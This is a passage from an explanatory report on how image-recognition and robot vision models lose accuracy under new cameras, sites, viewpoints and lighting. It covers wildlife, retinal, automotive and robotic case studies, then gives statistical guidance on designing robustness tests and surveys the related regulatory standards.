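The test at familiar sites met the usual standard of fairness because it used pictures the network had not seen, but its score overstated accuracy on whole pictures from new sites by 22 percentage points. The cameras take pictures in short bursts. Even when Beery and colleagues counted a burst as correct if the network got any one of its pictures right, accuracy on whole pictures fell from 85.1% at familiar sites to 71.3% at new ones.

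The new sites differed from the familiar ones in background, camera angle, lighting and sometimes the type of camera. For example, some cameras used infrared light at night and others used a white flash. New species can't explain the loss, because all the cameras were in one region and the overall mix of species was similar at familiar and new sites.

Cropping removes most of the background, but most of the loss in accuracy remains when measured on the probit scale, where it is about 0.65 for whole pictures and 0.54 for cropped ones. Cropping halves the loss in percentage points, but this doesn't show that the background causes half of it, because accuracy on cropped pictures was also higher to begin with and the error rate more than doubled in both rows. The remaining loss could come from the angle, the light, the type of camera or the bits of background still visible around the animal.

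Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region because the backgrounds are new and some species are missing from the training data. They propose finding the animals with a general detector and training a classifier on a small set of labelled pictures from the new region. *WildIng* (2026) compares pictures from the African savanna with pictures from the American Southwest. The African pictures come from Scoutguard cameras, but the American camera models are unknown, so nobody can separate the effect of the camera from that of the continent.

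A larger test uses iWildCam, the wildlife dataset in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shifts in practical tasks. iWildCam has 203,029 pictures from 323 cameras. According to *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), researchers use 243 of the cameras for training, 32 for tuning and 48 for testing.

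Koh and colleagues found that models with standard training did substantially worse under the shift in all ten datasets. However, they had chosen the datasets partly because of these drops, and left out several whose shifts caused no appreciable loss, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different places. Their collection therefore can't show how often a new site or camera lowers accuracy.

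Even for iWildCam, the size of the loss depends on the score. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts* (2023) found no drop in plain accuracy at the new cameras and suggests that training on so many cameras may have prevented overfitting. But iWildCam is usually scored by macro F1. This combines how many of a species' pictures the model finds with how often the model is right when it names that species, then averages the results over all species.

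Suppose two common species make up 95% of the pictures and 18 rare ones the other 5%. If accuracy stays at 90% for the common species but falls from 50% to 20% for the rare ones, overall accuracy drops only from 88% to 86.5%, while the average of the per-species accuracies falls from 54% to 27%. A biologist looking for a rare cat would badly underestimate the decline by relying on overall accuracy.

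### Tissue slides and retina photographs

Camelyon17, another dataset in WILDS, contains 455,954 small patches of tissue images from five hospitals. Miller and colleagues found that standard accuracy on these images was almost useless for predicting accuracy at a new hospital. Researchers train models on images from three hospitals, tune them on images from a fourth and test them on images from the fifth. The test hospital may differ in its patients, stains and scanners, and one test hospital isn't enough to separate the effects of these differences.

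Photographs of the retina are a better-documented case. In Thailand, nurses and technicians photograph the eyes of people with diabetes to check for damage that could blind them. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested an algorithm for this task on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. All of the images were gradable, or clear enough for a confident diagnosis, so the test couldn't measure how often a clinic would fail to produce a usable image.

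Google researchers Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then studied the system in use, observing and interviewing nurses in eleven Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They found that conditions in the clinics affected how well the system worked. Poor lighting, for example, left some photographs ungradable. This problem is separate from how the model recognises disease, but it matters just as much to a patient who has to see a specialist because the photograph failed.

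Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, later analysed 19,408 images from the national programme, of which 20.9% were ungradable. The table separates the images by camera and gives the algorithm's sensitivity (the share of cases with disease that it detected) on the gradable ones.

| Camera | Megapixels | Ungradable images | Sensitivity on gradable images |
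|---|---|---|---|
| Kowa Nonmyd | 2 | 42.9% | 93.5% |
| Kowa Nonmyd α-DIII | 8 | 19.3% | 96.6% |
| Kowa Nonmyd 7 | 10 | 15.4% | 97.9% |
| Kowa Nonmyd WX | 12 | 5.8% | 89.7% |
| Kowa VX 10 α | 12.3 | 13.9% | 98.7% |
| Kowa VX 20 | 15 | 11.5% | 91.9% |
| Kowa Nonmyd 7 | 16 | 28.3% | 94.6% |
| Nidek AFC 210 | 18 | 21.8% | 98.4% |

The share of ungradable images varies much more between cameras than sensitivity does. The lowest sensitivity, 89.7%, has a wide confidence interval, from 75.8% to 97.1%, so it may not reflect a real weakness with that camera. If an algorithm is right on 95% of gradable images but 20.9% of all images are ungradable, it gives a correct diagnosis for 0.791 × 95%, or about 75%, of all images.

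The camera with the most megapixels produced more ungradable images than most of the others, so resolution alone doesn't explain the differences. We also can't attribute all the differences to the cameras, because each one photographed different patients. People with ungradable images were 66 years old on average, compared with 58 for everyone else, so a camera in a clinic with older patients would look worse than it is. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge this and write that it would be ideal to photograph the same patients with every camera.

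A later field study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its result during the visit, and specialists checked every image as a precaution. Accuracy stayed high in the field, at 94.7% for detecting disease that threatens sight. But 31.5% of patients were referred for eye disease, low vision or ungradable images, and this combined figure doesn't show how many were referred only because of a bad photograph.

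### Cameras on cars

A sports car and a truck carry different numbers of cameras in different places, so a model trained on one vehicle's set of cameras, or rig, may do badly on another's. The effect of the rig is hard to isolate with real vehicles because they also drive down different streets. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by replaying the same 115 scenes for 14 rigs in a driving simulator. Traffic, weather and objects stayed the same, so only the number, position, direction and field of view of the cameras differed.

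They trained four object detectors on one rig at a time and tested them on the others. The loss from rig i to rig j is

(average precision on rig i − average precision on rig j) / average precision on rig i,

where both scores belong to the detector trained on rig i. When the field of view changed to one that the training rig had lacked, three of the four detectors lost nearly all their average precision. The fourth, Fast-BEV, did about as badly on rigs designed for a fire engine and a heavy truck.

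Scores on the training rig didn't indicate this weakness. The three detectors had similar average precision there (0.163, 0.155 and 0.149), and the most accurate one collapsed along with the others. These scores are low, however, and each detector learned from only 80 short scenes, so carmakers' systems, with much more training data, might cope better.

The formula also combines the loss from a harder rig with the loss from an unfamiliar layout. Suppose a detector scores 0.16 on the rig it was trained on and 0.10 on another, a loss of 37.5%. If a detector trained on the second rig would score only 0.12 there, then 0.04 of the 0.06 lost comes from the second rig being harder to use, perhaps because it has fewer cameras, and the other 0.02 comes from the unfamiliar layout.

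Bader and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the difficulty of a new rig from its measurements. They pair the cameras of rigs A and B so that the total difference is as small as possible. For each pair, the difference is

C = λ_t × distance + λ_r × angle + λ_f × difference in field of view.

The distance between the two rigs, which they call Rig Contrastive Distance, is

D = α × (average C) + (1 − α) × |N_A − N_B| / max(N_A, N_B),

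where N_A and N_B are the numbers of cameras. The predicted loss is K × D. They fitted α, K and the three weights to losses they had measured on one rig and five variants of it.

For the detector BEVDet, the fitted values are λ_t = 2.427, λ_f = 0.227, α = 0.679 and K = 0.232. If the formula takes distances in metres and fields of view in degrees, the predicted loss is about 10% when every camera moves by 25 cm, and about 89% when every camera's field of view widens from 65 to 90 degrees. The second prediction fits the observed collapse.

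For camera rigs not used to fit the formula, the predicted order of difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.80 with the actual order for three detectors, but only 0.10 for Fast-BEV. A carmaker could therefore use the formula to decide which rigs to test first, but not as a substitute for testing. Bader and colleagues call predictions of the exact score unstable.

They also conclude that the cameras' positions matter most, because λ_t is the largest weight. This doesn't follow, since the weights apply to quantities in different units. When they removed the position term, the rank correlation hardly changed for two of the three detectors, whereas removing the field-of-view term lowered it by about 0.4. Position was the most important term only for the third detector, PETR.

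Training on several rigs only partly solved the problem. A detector trained on a mix of six rigs, with no more data in total than before, scored 38%, 71% and 48% lower on three new rigs than detectors trained on those rigs. On average, it did better than detectors trained on a single other rig, but the best of those did at least as well.

### Robots with a moved camera

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Many of these models complete nearly all the tasks in LIBERO, a common benchmark of simulated household tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tasks while changing one condition at a time. One test changed the position, direction and field of view of the external camera, and another changed the shadows and the brightness, direction and colour of the light. The table gives success rates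 in per cent for six of the ten models tested and the average over all ten.

| Model | Standard tasks | Different camera view | Different light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 |
| Average of all ten | 90.6 | 28.5 | 61.0 |

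Changing the camera view lowered success by 62 points on average and changing the light lowered it by 30, although both figures depend on how large the changes were. The tasks and objects stayed the same, so new tasks can't explain these losses.

Standard scores predicted poorly how much a model would lose when the camera moved. UniVLA fell from 95.2% on the standard tasks to 4.3% with the different camera view, while π0-fast fell from 85.5% to 66.4%. The standard ranking still had some use, since its top three models came second to fourth in the camera test. But choosing the model with the highest standard score would have meant missing π0-fast, which did best with the moved camera.

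A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a lot. The test left this camera in place, so models that use it still had one familiar view. When Fei and colleagues replaced the external camera's picture with a black frame, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. A model with a wrist camera may therefore do well in the camera test without being better at interpreting an external view from a new angle.

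Moving the camera affects a robot more than a classifier. A teapot's label stays the same from a new angle, but a robot has to translate what it sees into movements relative to its own base. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, explain that models usually learn this translation implicitly for the camera positions in their training data. If the camera turns by 15 degrees around the robot and the model still uses the old translation, a 20 cm movement ends about 5 cm from its target (2 × 20 × sin 7.5°), so the robot can miss a cup that the model recognises perfectly. In a simulated test, a 15-degree turn lowered π0's success rate from 65.3% to 6.3%.

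### Policies that tolerate a moved camera

A policy is the part of a robot's software that chooses its movements. Li and colleagues changed two existing policies to predict movements relative to the camera and to estimate separately how the camera is turned relative to the robot. A fixed calculation then combines the two predictions. The policies don't need measurements of the camera's position.

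The researchers tested this method, CamVLA, on a real robot arm with five tasks, such as wiping a table and putting a cup in a bowl. They trained the policies on views from five camera positions, then turned three test cameras by up to 15 degrees around the robot. Each success rate in the table is a percentage of 300 attempts.

| Policy | Original view | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 39.3 | 16.0 |
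| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0 | 68.0 | 55.3 | 29.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7 | 52.0 | 35.7 | 14.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 80.7 | 72.3 | 53.0 | 33.0 |

CamVLA improved success at every angle, including by about 16 points when the camera had not moved. Between the original view and 15 degrees, π0 lost 47 points without CamVLA and 50 with it, while GR00T lost 50 without it and 48 with it. The policies with CamVLA are therefore clearly the better choice for a moved camera, but mostly because they succeed more often in general. They did keep a larger share of their original success at 15 degrees (37% rather than 25% for π0, and 41% rather than 23% for GR00T).

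*An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (Nakura, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a policy that is given the camera's measured position. For each small patch of the image, the policy uses that position and a depth map to calculate where that part of the scene lies relative to the robot. That part of the scene keeps the same coordinates when the camera moves.

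In a simulated task, the robot had to open a cabinet door and was scored on how far it opened the door, as a percentage of an expert's result. The policy scored 69.1 with fixed cameras and 64.4 with cameras in random positions during training and testing. A policy that received the camera's position as a separate input dropped from 63.6 to 39.5, so performance depended on how the policy used the camera's position, not just on having it.

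The task was easier than the one Li and colleagues studied because the random test cameras came from the same range of positions as the training cameras, and the robot also had a wrist camera. The method requires accurate camera measurements, which become wrong if someone bumps the camera.

In *What to Ignore, What to React*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to make policies more robust by adding two penalties during training. One discourages a policy from changing its action when only irrelevant details change, such as the texture of the table. The other discourages it from repeating the same action when the target object has moved. Compared with ordinary training by trial and error, success rose by 16.6 points for one model and 9.1 for another, averaged over changes in viewpoint, lighting, textures, other objects and the target's pose. The policies also improved under new lighting,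 although the researchers had not varied the lighting when calculating the penalties.

### Glass, shadows and unusual angles

Robots also need to answer questions about a scene and find objects in it. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested these abilities in 16 vision-language models, using 7,183 examples with difficult materials, viewpoints, lighting or arrangements of objects. The images include transparent cups, glossy surfaces, views from above, deep shadows and cluttered tables. Existing datasets supplied 2,927 of them, and another 1,660 came from the web or the researchers' own cameras. The researchers made the other 2,596 by editing ordinary pictures with AI programs.

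For edited pictures, they could compare answers to the same question before and after the edit. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five families of open models.

| Model family | Original picture | Edited picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0 | 35.5 |
| Molmo2 | 12.2 | 11.5 |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0 | 9.9 |

The model family with the highest original score lost the most, 24 points, but remained the most accurate. Molmo2 and InternVL3.5 lost almost nothing because their original scores were already low, so their small losses don't show that they are robust.

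This comparison rules out a change of place or task as the cause. But it combines all four kinds of difficulty, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the models lost from viewpoint or lighting alone. The editing programs may also have left flaws in the pictures, although people checked every one.

For the full benchmark, Wu and colleagues report accuracy separately for 16 conditions. GPT-5.5 was right on 50.0% of images from extreme viewpoints, 41.8% of very dark images and 33.1% of cluttered ones. These scores also don't measure how much each condition lowers accuracy, because each condition has its own images and questions. Accuracy on cluttered images may be low only because people ask harder questions about crowded tables.

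The strict scoring also made the results look worse. In about 61% of the examples, the model has to point at something or draw a box around it, and a box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 95% of the area the two cover together. A box 100 pixels wide fails if it is 3 pixels too far to the right, since 97/103 is 94%. GPT-5.5 got 15.0% of the boxes right by this rule but 80.3% when an overlap of 50% was enough. Its overall score of 46.2%, compared with 58.1% for the best open model, therefore doesn't show that it usually failed to find the object. The models also had to answer in at most 64 tokens (short pieces of text), which left little room for reasoning.

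Wu and colleagues also tested a way to repair difficult pictures before a model answers questions about them. A small Qwen model identifies the problem, such as poor light, and an image editor tries to correct it. Accuracy rose from 43.2% to 49.0%. But the editor was one of the two programs used to make the edited test pictures, so some of the gain may come from undoing its own changes. The test would have to be repeated on real photographs alone to measure how much the method helps with an actual camera.

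## How should a test be designed to support a claim about new conditions?

The photographs a tester should take with the ceiling-mounted camera depend on what the test is meant to establish. A few hundred ordinary pictures from the warehouse can show how often the model is wrong there, but not whether the angle or the dim light causes the errors. They will also probably miss a rare view on which the model always fails.

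### Stating the claim

"The model is robust" is too vague to test. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that robustness isn't a fixed property of a system. A testable claim has to name the aspect of performance that should stay stable, the changes it should withstand, the environment and the largest acceptable drop. For the warehouse, the buyer might write:

*For the 300 products in stock, photographed by this type of camera from 3 to 5 metres up, looking down at 30 to 70 degrees, in light of 20 to 500 lux, the model names at least 95% correctly.*

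The buyer should also say whether the 95% is an average or has to hold in every part of the range, since a good average can hide poor accuracy in dim light.

The test should also account for how much harm each kind of error causes. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a video filter for children, which should block a harmless video rather than show a harmful one, while a shop looking for thieves may accept some false alarms. If a wrong product name causes more trouble in the warehouse than no name, the test should count wrong and missing names separately.

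### Photographs from the place of use

The best way to estimate average accuracy in the warehouse is to test on a random sample of the camera's own pictures. The tester picks random times over several weeks, including nights, and keeps every picture, because throwing out the blurred ones would make the test too easy. Each condition then appears about as often as it does in use, so the tester doesn't need to weight the results by condition. With 1,000 independent pictures and 90% accuracy, the standard error is about one percentage point.

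A condition that occurs in 1% of pictures will appear in only about ten of a random sample of 1,000. The tester can deliberately collect more pictures of that condition, then correct for the extra ones by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the pictures in use. If the model is right on 60% of 200 pictures from the rare condition and 92% of 800 others, its estimated accuracy in use is 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 92%, or about 91.7%.

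This design covers one warehouse during a few weeks, and the result may no longer hold once the owner changes the lamps. It also gives weak evidence about causes, because accuracy may be lower at night if the night shift handles different products.

### Changing the conditions on purpose

To find what causes a change in score, the tester photographs the same objects under several settings and keeps everything else the same. Using the same objects also makes the comparison more precise, because an object that is hard to recognise lowers the score under every setting. Suppose a model is right about 80% of the time under each of two settings, with one photograph of each object per setting. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 5.7 percentage points if each setting uses a different 100 objects, and 4 points if both use the same 100 and the results have a correlation of 0.5.

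Changing one factor at a time can miss the worst combination. For example, a model might perform only slightly worse in dim light or from an overhead view, but much worse when the two are combined.

| | Bright light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|
| From the side | 95% | 90% |
| From above | 85% | 50% |

A tester who starts with side views in bright light and changes one factor at a time sees accuracy fall by 5 points for one factor and 10 for the other. Subtracting both losses from the starting accuracy predicts 80% for views from above in dim light, which is 30 points too high. Multiplying the accuracies measured after each separate change, as Abbas and Deny did, predicts 76.5%, which is also much too high.

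Covering every combination of ten viewpoints, five light levels and five cameras takes 250 photographs of each object, but 50 are enough to include every pair of settings. At the first viewpoint, the tester uses cameras 1 to 5 in order under light levels 1 to 5. At each new viewpoint, the tester starts with the next camera in the sequence, returning to camera 1 after camera 5. This pairs every camera with every viewpoint and every light level. The plan can still miss a failure that occurs only with one particular combination of viewpoint, light level and camera.

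Controlled photographs don't show how often each condition occurs in use, so their overall average is weak evidence of performance in the warehouse. The set-up can also affect the result, as it did with Yuan and colleagues' larger prints, so it is better to photograph the real products.

### Searching for failures

If the buyer needs the model to recognise a product from every direction, neither design is enough, because both sample only some directions. A search for the worst view is more likely to find a failure, and one failure confirmed by a real photograph refutes the claim.

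A search that finds no failure is weaker evidence, because another method or a longer search might have found one. A robustness guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, discusses a similar limit. A tester can rotate a picture of a car by 5 degrees and check that a classifier still labels it "car", but the result holds only for that picture.

A search for failures looks for bad views on purpose, so the share of searches that find one isn't an error rate. To learn how much a failure matters, the tester can take 100 photographs from random viewpoints within, say, 10 degrees of the failing one. If the model fails on 30 of them, moving the camera may be worthwhile, but if it fails on only one, the problem may hardly ever occur in use.

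### Many photographs of few objects

Controlled tests often include many photographs of each object, and these aren't independent. A model that fails on a teapot in one picture will probably fail on the same teapot in the next. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), Kish proposed the usual correction, the design effect, in 1965 for surveys that question people in groups. With m photographs of each object, it is

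design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the share of the variation in the results that lies between objects and not between photographs of the same object. Dividing the number of photographs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent images that would be equally informative.

Suppose a test has 100 objects with 27 photographs of each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 26 × 0.5 = 14, so the 2,700 photographs provide about as much information as 193 independent images. The table shows other values of ρ, with standard errors for an accuracy of 80%.

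| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,700 | 0.8 points |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 750 | 1.5 points |
| 0.5 | 14 | 193 | 2.9 points |
| 1 | 27 | 100 | 4.0 points |

More photographs of the same objects would hardly help. With ρ = 0.5, 100 objects cannot give an effective sample size above 200, however many photographs the tester takes. Spreading the 2,700 photographs over 200 objects would raise the effective sample size to about 372.

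Testers rarely know ρ in advance, but they can calculate the standard error from the results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for language model tests with related questions, which also works for photographs of the same object. Score each of the n photographs 1 or 0. For each object, add up the differences between its scores and the overall average, and call the sum D. Then

standard error ≈ √(sum of D² over all objects) / n.

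If a model always recognises 80 of the 100 objects and never the other 20, the formula gives 4 points, the same as for 100 independent images. The formula is reliable only with a fair number of objects.

### A run without errors

A model that makes no errors on n independent images may still have a true error rate above zero. If its error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Sixty images without an error support a claim of at least 95% accuracy, but a claim of at most one error in 1,000 requires 3,000.

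The rule gives too low a bound on the error rate when images come in groups. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that grouping makes an error-free run more likely at the same error rate, because errors occur in bunches and a small sample of groups can miss them all. If a model makes no errors on 2,700 photographs of 100 objects, the rule gives a bound of 0.11% when every photograph is counted separately, but 1.6% with the effective sample size of 193.

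That second figure is only a rough guide, because the design effect corrects the variance, not the probability of seeing no errors. The paper recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each object has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With ρ = 0.5, this gives about 0.8%. But ρ can't be estimated from a run with no errors, because the results don't vary. The cautious choice is to count only the objects, which gives 3/100, or 3%.

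None of these bounds holds if a developer corrects the model's errors and then tests it on the same images again.

### Test cameras and training cameras

If a developer splits a collection of photographs at random, nearly identical pictures from one camera can end up in both the training set and the test set. To support a claim about new cameras or new sites, the developer has to keep all pictures from the test cameras or sites out of training. Choosing between versions of the model requires a third group of cameras, because picking the version that does best on the test cameras makes the test score too high. If the claim is only about a camera that is already installed, testing on pictures from later weeks is enough.

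When only a few cameras are available, the developer can train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each camera. The report should give the score for each camera, because the spread shows how much a new camera can matter. This procedure tests several versions of the model, each trained on slightly different data, so the final version may do somewhat better or worse.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends judging sample size mainly by the number of independent groups, and it lists images from one scanner as an example of related data. By that standard, a million pictures from five cameras are a sample of five. If a model does well enough on all five and they are a random sample, up to 45% of such cameras could still give it trouble, at the same 95% level. (The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/5). The shortcut 3/n works well only for n above about 30.)

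A tester can separate the camera's effect from the site's by using every camera at every site. This wasn't possible with the data from the Thai eye clinics, because each camera photographed different patients.

### Reporting by condition

A report should give the accuracy for each condition and the number of objects and photographs used to measure it. A reader with another camera can then weight the figures by how often each condition occurs in that camera's photographs.

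As with ObjectNet's settings, some conditions will have low scores by chance. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% in each of 20 conditions, and the tester takes 50 independent pictures in each. The standard error of each score is 5.7 points, so the lowest of the 20 scores will be around 69% on average. Before concluding that the model does worse in the lowest-scoring condition, the tester should test it on new pictures taken in that condition.

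### Images that people can't recognise either

Some test pictures may contain too little information for anyone to name the object. Asking several people to label the whole test set, with no time limit, helps separate these pictures from those that are hard only for the model. Suppose people recognise 900 of 1,000 pictures, and the model is right on 720 of those and 20 of the others. It then scores 74% overall and 80% on the pictures people recognise.

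Both figures are useful. The second better measures what the model could have done with the available information, but the first includes pictures that the buyer's system will also have to handle. Reporting only the second would bring back the kind of selection that made ImageNet's photographs easier.

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) proposes that a vision component should be unaffected by safety-related changes to an image, at least within the range that doesn't affect people. The requirement has two versions, one that the answers stay correct and one that they stay the same. Testing 13 image classifiers against these requirements revealed weaknesses that existing methods missed.

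A program can still be more accurate than people, because it can read some dark pictures that look black on a monitor. For those pictures, the tester should brighten the image before asking people, or photograph the scene again at a longer exposure to check the label.

### Keeping the test images new

A model may have been trained on public test images, or on near-copies of them. Developers with access to the training data can search it for them, as CLIP's developers did. Buyers of a commercial model usually can't, so their safest option is to take new photographs and not publish them. They should also check the provider's terms, because the provider could train a later version on pictures they upload for a test.

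A product can be familiar to a model even when the test photographs are new. For example, its training data may include thousands of catalogue pictures of the same teapot. That is fine for a claim about products in stock, but a claim about future products would need a test on objects released after the model was trained.

### What official documents ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including some in healthcare and law enforcement, to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, but Tamponi and colleagues point out that it gives no metrics or thresholds. A recital in the Act mentions mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. In a non-binding guide, AESIA accordingly expects high-risk systems to detect when this happens. A test of that detection has to include pictures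 from outside the stated range, such as warehouse pictures taken at 5 lux, and check whether the system stops or warns.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness among the areas where it has requested standards. These standards are late, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the delay as one reason complying with the AI Act has been harder than expected. The amendment postpones the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

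The most relevant draft is prEN 18281, on evaluating computer vision systems. The scope of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes accuracy metrics as measurements at one point in time, under defined test conditions, that don't guarantee stable performance under other operating conditions. CEN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the draft, lists its publication date as March 2027.

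Robustness is getting its own standard. The draft on computer vision still refers readers to prEN 18229-2 for robustness, but by July 2026 that number referred to a standard on transparency, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Robustness is now Part 5 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and the German project for that part began only on 4 August 2026. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, covers statistical methods for testing robustness.

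ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers hazards caused by a system's inadequate specification or performance. An example would be a camera system that has no fault but misses a pedestrian against the low sun. The standard offers a general framework for arguing that the remaining risk is reasonable. The 2022 edition is still current, but ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue* reports that a working group has prepared a draft of the second edition.

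In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. The 67-page document recommends managing risks and data over a product's whole life, not only before approval (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, and the FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance documents, which has lower priority than the A-list (Chen, 2026, *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*).
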